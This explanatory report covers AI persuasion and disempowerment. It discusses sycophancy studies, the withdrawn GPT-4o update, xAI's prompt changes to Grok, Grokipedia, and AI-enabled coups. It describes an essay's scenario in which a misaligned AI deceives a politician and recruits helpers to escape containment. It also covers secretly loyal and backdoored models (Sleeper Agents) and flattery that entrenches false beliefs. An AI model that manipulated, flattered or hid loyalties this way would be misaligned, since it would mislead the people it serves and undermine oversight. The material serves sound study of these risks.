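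Participants also heard only one side. In an election, both parties could use the same models, and much of the models' effect might cancel out. The debate experiments described earlier suggest that people judge better when an equally able opponent can point out errors, provided the people judging can check some of what they hear. Competition would protect people much less if one company supplied the models to both sides and decided which positions they would argue well.

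The results may also depend on the kind of belief tested. Many people have weak opinions about policy, and the AI's lead was larger among those who knew less about the issue. Giving £1 or a signature is also a small commitment. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade an engineer to switch off a safety system when the engineer knew they could lose their job for it.

The weak link between opinions and actions makes it harder to draw conclusions in either direction. An AI could change many people's opinions without changing what they do. But a system trying to escape control might not need to convert anyone who thought it should stay contained, because it could look for people who already sympathised with it and get them to act. The petition experiments came closer to measuring this.

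### The dispute over extreme persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than these fears suggest. In *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people evolved ways to judge claims and the people making them, because anyone who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit. In the words of the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Mercier thinks misinformation "really is barely a problem today".

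The experiments partly support Mercier, since no persuader came close to changing everyone's mind and most of the change faded. The finding that people could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones is harder for him to explain. He could reply that the participants had no reason to check, because nothing they cared about depended on the answer. That may well be true, but a busy official who reads an AI summary of a minor report has similarly little reason to check it.

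Simon and Altay (2025) make a related argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. Commentators had predicted that AI would have outsized effects on the 2024 elections, but it did not, and traditional sources of influence mattered much more. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay note that it is difficult to persuade large numbers of people by any method. Simon adds, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that an AI able to skew elections "isn't even close", and that a slow loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so those elections are little guide to what AI can now do in a conversation, though the difficulty of getting voters to have that conversation has changed less.

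These arguments are mainly about mass persuasion, and an AI that wanted power might not need it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, argues that a powerful system would probably only need to make people believe slightly unusual things at the right moment. It does not claim that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. In its main example, an AI wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI's advice has often proved surprisingly good, and the politician once ignored its warning about a bill, with serious consequences. The AI now says that the adviser is disloyal. A think-tank report and many letters from constituents seem to support this, but AI wrote or shaped them. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

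The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen. The essay notes that the Pentagon and many legislative staff already use it. The second is that people resist beliefs that go against their interests. The essay argues that trusting a very capable adviser will usually be in their interest, because politicians who double-check everything will be slower than rivals who don't. The third is that someone will expose the lie. The essay argues that people often keep false beliefs despite correction, and that the AI may control which corrections they see. A rival AI could help, but only if it wanted to expose the lie and was able to.

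No experiment has tested a situation like this. The participants met a stranger for 14 minutes, while the politician already trusts the AI because of its past advice, so the experiments could greatly underestimate the AI's influence. They could also overestimate it, because the politician has a strong reason to check the accusation and can ask the adviser. The example also assumes that the AI is misaligned, that there are no effective safeguards and that, if there are several systems, they cooperate. The outcome depends less on the AI's eloquence than on whether the politician has a source of information that the AI does not influence. Lange's conditions for deferring to AI would also help, because a record of good advice on bridges and budgets is weak evidence that the AI is right about a colleague's loyalty.

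*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power by helping ambitious people rise much as twentieth-century dictators did, or by winning over the head of an AI company. Critics in its comments reply that evolution has probably made humans very good at persuading each other, so AI may overtake people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. The historical examples are also weak evidence because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. The essay answers that an AI could back many people at once and drop those who made no progress.

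Suppose, for illustration with made-up numbers, that 1,000 people could each give an AI the access it wants, and that it has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading each of them. If it can try all of them, it has about a 63% chance of persuading at least one. But if each person who refuses has a one in 100 chance of reporting the attempt, and the first report prevents any further attempts, the AI's chance of succeeding falls to about 9%. An organisation could therefore protect itself better by making such attempts easy to report than by trying to hire people who can't be persuaded.

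### How the rules treat manipulation

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must assess "harmful manipulation" as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

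It is unclear how well these rules fit the methods that worked in the experiments. The most persuasive chatbots mostly gave people information, much of it accurate, and nobody had told them to lie. A campaign using such a chatbot could spread many false claims without anyone choosing to deceive. Regulators would then have to decide whether a company is responsible for those claims if it knows its model becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive.

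AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion is among the most severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and said it would instead rely on measures such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the framework's threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. Both decisions came before the experiments with debaters and canvassers.

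The models have argued for whatever researchers asked. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots from all four companies accepted the persuasion task in every conversation. Making chatbots refuse more of these requests would not affect the small open models that anyone can retrain. Limiting how much an AI may write in a political conversation might work better, since a limit removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. But it would also make it harder for an AI to explain a complicated subject honestly, as Kenton and colleagues' word limit did in debates.

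The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to run several of these experiments, does not let the researchers share most of the conversations with outsiders, partly because they contain personal information. It is also concerned that records of which conversations changed people's minds could help someone train a more persuasive model.

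## How users let an AI judge for them, in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In ordinary use, people often ask chatbots to make judgments and decisions for them. They describe a quarrel and ask who was right, or ask for the exact words to send to a former partner. Someone who simply accepts the answer has let the chatbot judge for them, even though nobody set out to persuade them. This differs from the persuasion experiments, in which researchers told chatbots to change people's minds.

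In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations, randomly sampled from one week of consumer use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person believes false things about it, makes value judgments that do not reflect their own values, or acts against those values. This definition applies to one person in one situation, not to humanity as a whole. Losing a skill does not count in itself, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

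A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, or whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about the illness. That potential exists even if the doctor is excellent.

| What the user might do | Example from the conversations | Severe potential | At 100 million conversations a day |
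|---|---|---|---|
| Believe something false | Claude confirms that technical glitches and coincidences prove a conspiracy against the user | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Hand over a value judgment | Claude calls a partner "toxic" and says the user must leave | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Hand over an action | Claude writes every message to a romantic interest and says when to send it | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

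The last column applies Claude's rates to an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues consider that number conservative, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, nearly 28 million of the chatbot's conversations a year would have severe potential for false beliefs. But the researchers expect rates to vary a lot between companies, because models behave differently and attract different users.

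Milder cases were much more common. Mild potential of each kind appeared in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. At the moderate level, the most common kind was users handing over actions, which appeared in about 1 in 113 conversations.

The rates were highest for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. The rate was about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that people used mainly for personal advice could therefore have much higher overall rates than Claude, even if it gave the same answers.

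### How far to trust the ratings

AI models analysed the conversations in the main sample without any person reading them. A small Claude model first discarded those with little relevance, such as coding help, which left 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" and described what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group so that the researchers could see patterns without identifying anyone.

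To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 other conversations for the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would do so for every label except "severe".

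A test on 50 conversations also reveals little about very rare cases. Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 conversations in the main sample as having severe potential for false beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it examined, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The initial filter made the opposite error. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that should have received a moderate or severe rating on at least one measure. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture, not a precise count.

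Even a perfect rater would see only what the user and Claude wrote. If Claude agrees that someone's partner is abusive, the rater may not be able to tell whether that is true, because the partner is not there to give another account. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow what people did next.

Some users did return or continue the conversation after acting. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell Claude. They are also less certain than the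 main ratings, because the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test them on.

### What users asked for and how they rated it

False beliefs in these conversations most often grew through sycophancy. Claude emphatically agreed with something the user already suspected, the user built on its agreement, and the claims became more elaborate. Claude seldom made up facts. When users handed over value judgments or actions, they usually asked directly, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "what should I do", and rarely argued with the answer. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily gave up their judgment and that Claude went along with it instead of encouraging them to think for themselves.

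Users also tended to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential of any kind received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but this is partly circular, since the researchers treated regret as one of the signs. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false.

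Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. People were discussing personal matters more often, but the rates also rose within those topics. The rise began around the release of two new Claude models and continued gradually over several months, so the models alone probably do not explain it. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make these conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers could not separate these causes.

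A developer that trains on such ratings may reward the model for making users' judgments for them, depending on what else the training rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgment. Selecting answers this way did not much change the share that were disempowering.

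### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI had given users' ratings more influence, which produced a model that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

Users soon posted examples. CNN (2025) reported that one user told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and gone on a "spiritual awakening journey", and it replied "I am so proud of you". Another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT answered that this was not wrong and simply showed what the user valued. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, according to Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. People chose which screenshots to share, and some were testing the model with absurd claims, so the examples do not show how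 often ChatGPT behaved this way.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

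OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Users' approval had helped to shape the model and then helped to justify its release, so a fault that users liked could get through both training and release checks.

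OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a release. Less obvious flattery may be harder to remove. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler warned that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Carlsmith made the same point about training models not to lie.

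### What flattery does to people's decisions

The strongest evidence that flattering advice can distort judgment comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

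Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one less ready to take their side. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a reply about an imagined conflict. Telling people the reply came from an AI did not protect them from these effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that people also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

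These experiments compare two kinds of AI advice, so they do not show whether talking to an ordinary chatbot is worse than deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that had no chatbot. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before getting any advice, each person said which way they were leaning.

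The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But among people who initially leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot made more similar choices than those who decided without it. Using it reduced the gap between the two sides' choices by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version reduced the gap less, but did not widen it.

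Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. That is easier with an investment problem than with a quarrel, where the chatbot has heard only one side. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since a moderately sycophantic chatbot may improve many decisions and still make people worse at seeing their own part in a conflict.

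How much flattery people want also seems to depend on the subject. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three chatbots on a personal matter, and 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one to a neutral one and one that challenged them. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with an AI rated a deliberately objective version lower than the ordinary one for trust and satisfaction, but did not rate the sycophantic versions higher. This suggests that ordinary chatbots may already be about as flattering as people like.

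*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines people's records of extreme cases, in which delusions grew during conversations with chatbots. It reports that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Such records show how a chatbot can contribute to a delusion, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have developed one anyway.

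### Whether people notice a bad adviser

People can rely on an adviser safely if they stop when the advice turns out to be bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do stop. Psychology students answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer with some students and for a wrong answer with others. In the fifth, they had it disagree with every student.

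| Fifth question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Persuaded by a chatbot that had been right four times | Persuaded by a chatbot that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one the student was most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The one the student was most confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

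When students didn't have the correct answers, they trusted a chatbot that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Even students who had seen the chatbot fail four times often followed it on a question they were unsure about. They also could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

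The conversation itself was persuasive. The software persuaded 42% of students to give up the correct answer they were most confident in after a conversation, compared with 17% when it showed only a one-line recommendation. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

The questions were unusually hard and nothing important depended on the answers, so people might be more careful with a medical or financial decision. But in real life, people seldom learn the correct answer right after a conversation. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice will never find out how staying would have gone. In the Claude study, users gave up their own judgment most often on the subject of relationships.

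### A useful adviser or a lost habit

One interpretation of the Claude conversations is that people have found a useful adviser. Most users who let Claude judge for them did so deliberately and were pleased with the result. A person with no lawyer, therapist or sensible friend may get better advice from Claude than from anyone else available. The study's method could rate such a person high for disempowerment potential even if every answer was good, just as it would a patient who trusted an excellent doctor. Conlon and Schwardmann's results support this view, since flattering advice still left people slightly better informed.

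More worryingly, people may lose the habit of judging for themselves. In the most dependent conversations, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some said they could not think for themselves. About a quarter of moderately or severely dependent conversations involved users who had no human support left, or had rejected it. Using Claude may have made them dependent, or they may have turned to Claude because they were already struggling.

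Only a study that follows people over time could tell these apart, and the closest one so far did not test how well its participants made decisions without a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest were not given one. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they spent as much time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change.

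The evidence suggests that most users have more likely gained a useful adviser than lost the habit of judging for themselves. The main weakness of this evidence is that users' satisfaction is a poor measure of advice when they cannot find out whether it was good. A better test would randomly assign people to use a chatbot for personal decisions for a year, then compare their unaided judgment with that of people who had not used one.

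### What this can show about AGI

Claude gave verdicts because users asked for them, and OpenAI's training had rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing people. None of this requires an AI that seeks power. The results are relevant to passive loss of control because they show that an AI system could decide things for some people without having to overcome any resistance.

A system with goals of its own could take advantage of this. At Claude's rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 in which the user treated it as an extreme authority, for example by calling it "Master". Some of these would be role-play, and the classifier misread some Claude conversations in which users made Claude call *them* master. Few such users could give an AI access to anything important, though it might need only a few helpers.

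Sycophancy alone gives an AI little control over what people believe, because it mostly strengthens what each user already thought. A flattering chatbot could convince one user that the government is spying on them and another that they are a prophet, without moving either towards a view that the chatbot or its owner preferred. Users give an AI more control when they hand over value judgments and actions, because the answers then come from the model. If millions of people ask the same model whether to forgive someone, any bias in its answers will push them all in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether Claude's verdicts had such a bias.

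We also can't predict from these rates how people would use AGI. If its advice were much better, following it would more often be the right choice, and it might be better at recognising when a user needed a doctor instead of agreement. But people would catch it making mistakes less often, so they would have less reason to keep checking. We can learn little from consumer conversations about how ministers, judges or company directors use AI, and their reliance on it would matter far more for humanity's control over its future.

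People can often take back a decision they have handed to a chatbot, but they first have to notice that something has gone wrong. The Claude users who regretted their messages had noticed, and could decide for themselves the next time. Most users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs showed no sign of noticing a problem.

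## Grok and the power of an AI's owner over what it says is true

If millions of people ask the same chatbot for facts and judgments, the company that owns it can influence them all at once by changing how it answers. Some people therefore think the main danger comes from whoever controls the AI, whatever goals the AI might develop. The best-documented example is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on his social network X. xAI has changed Grok several times after Musk disliked an answer.

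People on both sides of American politics worry about the power of an AI's owner over what it says is true. In a speech on December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned that the people building AI would push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026) replies in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that Musk is the only owner who has been caught doing so.

### How xAI changed Grok's answers

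A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The company writes it in ordinary language and can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

In February 2025, Grok's prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee. On May 14, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI called this change unauthorised too, and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company then began publishing Grok's prompts.

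In June 2025, Grok answered that right-wing violence in the US tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, xAI officially instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

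The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, with the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, which encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. By July 11, the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

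xAI also had less control over the results than it wanted. On July 7, an update accidentally restored some old instructions for 16 hours. They told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to reinforce whatever users were already expressing, including hate speech.

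### Why Grok looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user asked the same question, and Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

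Nothing in the prompt told Grok to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok treated Musk's opinion as important because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it gave a long comparison of both sides. xAI confirmed most of this explanation on July 15. It added an instruction to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI also promised to fix the underlying model.

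If Willison and xAI are right, an owner's opinions can influence a model's answers even if nobody intends them to. People discovered this only because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had absorbed the same opinions in training would not have needed to search for them, so its searches would not have revealed the influence.

### Grokipedia

On October 27, 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI. Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda" and promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two encyclopedias and found that Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite twice as many sources, but a smaller share of those sources are reliable. Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times. These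 are a tiny fraction of its citations, but English Wikipedia doesn't cite either site.

Grokipedia also changes who can correct an error. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers argue over the edits in public. Grokipedia's readers can only suggest corrections, which xAI's model accepts or rejects, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains.

Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any entry had changed in more than three months. Until then, the system had settled most suggestions within minutes, according to ThePrint. Two automated accounts belonging to Grok had made 57.8% of all edit requests, and they were the first to stop making them, PPC Land reports. Readers asked Grokipedia to add that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had sold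 shares to the public in June, but it did not act on the requests. Reviews had resumed by the end of September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

The SpaceX example suggests neglect more than censorship. But for months, readers who knew an article was wrong had no way to correct it, and xAI had not told them that nobody was reviewing their suggestions.

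### What outsiders can see

An owner has at least three means of steering a model's answers, and some are much easier to detect than others.

| Means | What the owner can do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Tell the model how to treat a subject or a source | The wording, if the company publishes all of it |
| Post-training | Reward some kinds of answer more than others | Only the effect on answers |
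| Choice of sources | Decide what the model searches, trusts or ignores | The sources it cites, but rarely those it left out |

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, found that xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts for their main chatbots, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. But publishing prompts is only useful if the record is complete. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts did not appear in its published history of prompts. xAI was updating that history by hand.

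Outsiders can also disagree about which method an owner has used. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes Grok's move to the right mostly to fine-tuning, a form of post-training. Its example is a user who asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk promised to fix this "in the morning". The next day, Grok's answer was low fertility. A change made overnight is more likely to come from a new prompt than from new training. The Times also found that a business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts probably explain most of the shift that July.

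Changing a model's sources may have less effect than an owner expects. When Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, it cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets, but its answers still scored as liberal on two political quizzes. The underlying model came from another company, Perplexity, and seems to have kept its political leanings.

### How far Grok leans

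By 2026, xAI was advertising Grok's politics. A spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". The Washington Post tested that kind of claim in June by asking six models political questions. The next version, Grok 4.3, gave only right-leaning arguments more often than any other model, but it gave only left-leaning arguments even more often, in 40% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. On trans rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that subject, and suggests that Grok otherwise resembles its rivals because it learned from much the same data.

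A test in October had very different results. The research team Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told them not to avoid the question. Both models could search the web. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports that when the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. Grok refused to answer 375 of the 1,437 times it was asked, and GPT refused 313 times.

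These figures are weak evidence of what ordinary users see, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. In a further test, Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, and Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections. Because Convovo changed two things at once, this test can't establish whether the search results had been biasing Grok towards Republicans.

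Grokipedia's slant also varies with politicians' ideology, which makes it more complicated than simple favouritism. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. Its biographies of the most conservative politicians were further right than Wikipedia's, and those of the most liberal were further left. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money got no extra benefit, although a self-interested owner would have had most reason to interfere there.

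None of these studies measured what Grok or Grokipedia did to anyone's beliefs. In the persuasion experiment by Chen and colleagues, Grok changed people's opinions when told to, but that does not show how much a slight slant in everyday answers matters. Ordinary errors also make a slant harder to notice. When the company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

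### How a small group could use AI to take power

So far, Musk's influence over Grok has been obvious and often clumsy, and people who dislike it can use another chatbot. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much more dangerous form of ownership, arguing that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize and keep power.

They argue that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A general who attempts a coup needs soldiers to follow orders, and a president who ignores the courts needs officials to go along. Many such attempts have failed because too many of these people refused. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader would no longer need their consent.

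Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could become possible. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AI systems that obey only that person, for example by replacing human forces with machines under personal command. A few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Or someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve its users while working for someone else.

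Secret loyalties in AI models could spread widely before anyone discovered them. Governments and armies might adopt a secretly loyal model because it had passed every test. If AI systems were also doing most of the work of building their successors, that model could pass its loyalty on to the next generation, and very few people would need to know.

There is some evidence that a model can hide behaviour of this kind. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. But this was a simple response to a stated year, whereas a secretly loyal model would have to recognise for itself when it could help its master, and behave normally the rest of the time.

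The Grok incidents show that individual employees can also exercise an owner's power over an AI. If xAI's account of the February and May changes is right, employees acting without permission altered the answers of a chatbot used by millions of people. Users noticed quickly because the results were so strange. Someone installing a secret loyalty would try to avoid such obvious signs, and would more likely do it through training, which outsiders cannot inspect.

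The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the people a ruler needs, and on the group having a large lead, since rivals could otherwise use similar systems to resist. Neither condition holds today. If both did, the result could be a repressive world government of the kind Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Such a government would have little need to persuade anyone, but its AI could also be the population's source of facts and detect dissent early.

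### Why better control would not prevent it

An AI-enabled coup would not count as a loss of control under the international definition, because the system would be doing what someone intended and that person would still be in control. For everyone else, the outcome could be much the same as in Carlsmith's argument, where the danger comes from systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

Solving the technical problem of control could make a coup easier. A plotter would take a great risk by giving weapons to AI systems that might not obey, and methods that made models reliably obedient would remove that risk. Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the power of AI companies, but the two dangers can add to each other, since a model with goals of its own could help a plotter in order to gain power for itself.

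Some precautions help against both dangers. Testing for hidden goals could reveal a loyalty that someone secretly trained into a model as well as a goal that arose by accident, and good security makes it harder for an employee or a model to tamper with training. Obedience is more difficult, because a model that would refuse its developer's orders could stop a coup, but it might also refuse to let people correct it if its values were wrong.

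### Published rules, audits and competition

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But it should not deceive or sabotage those who legitimately oversee it. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society.

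In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

Such documents let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its owner promised. They constrain the owner only weakly, because the company can rewrite them or train a different model. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. A group planning a coup would be more likely to use an internal model that the public never sees.

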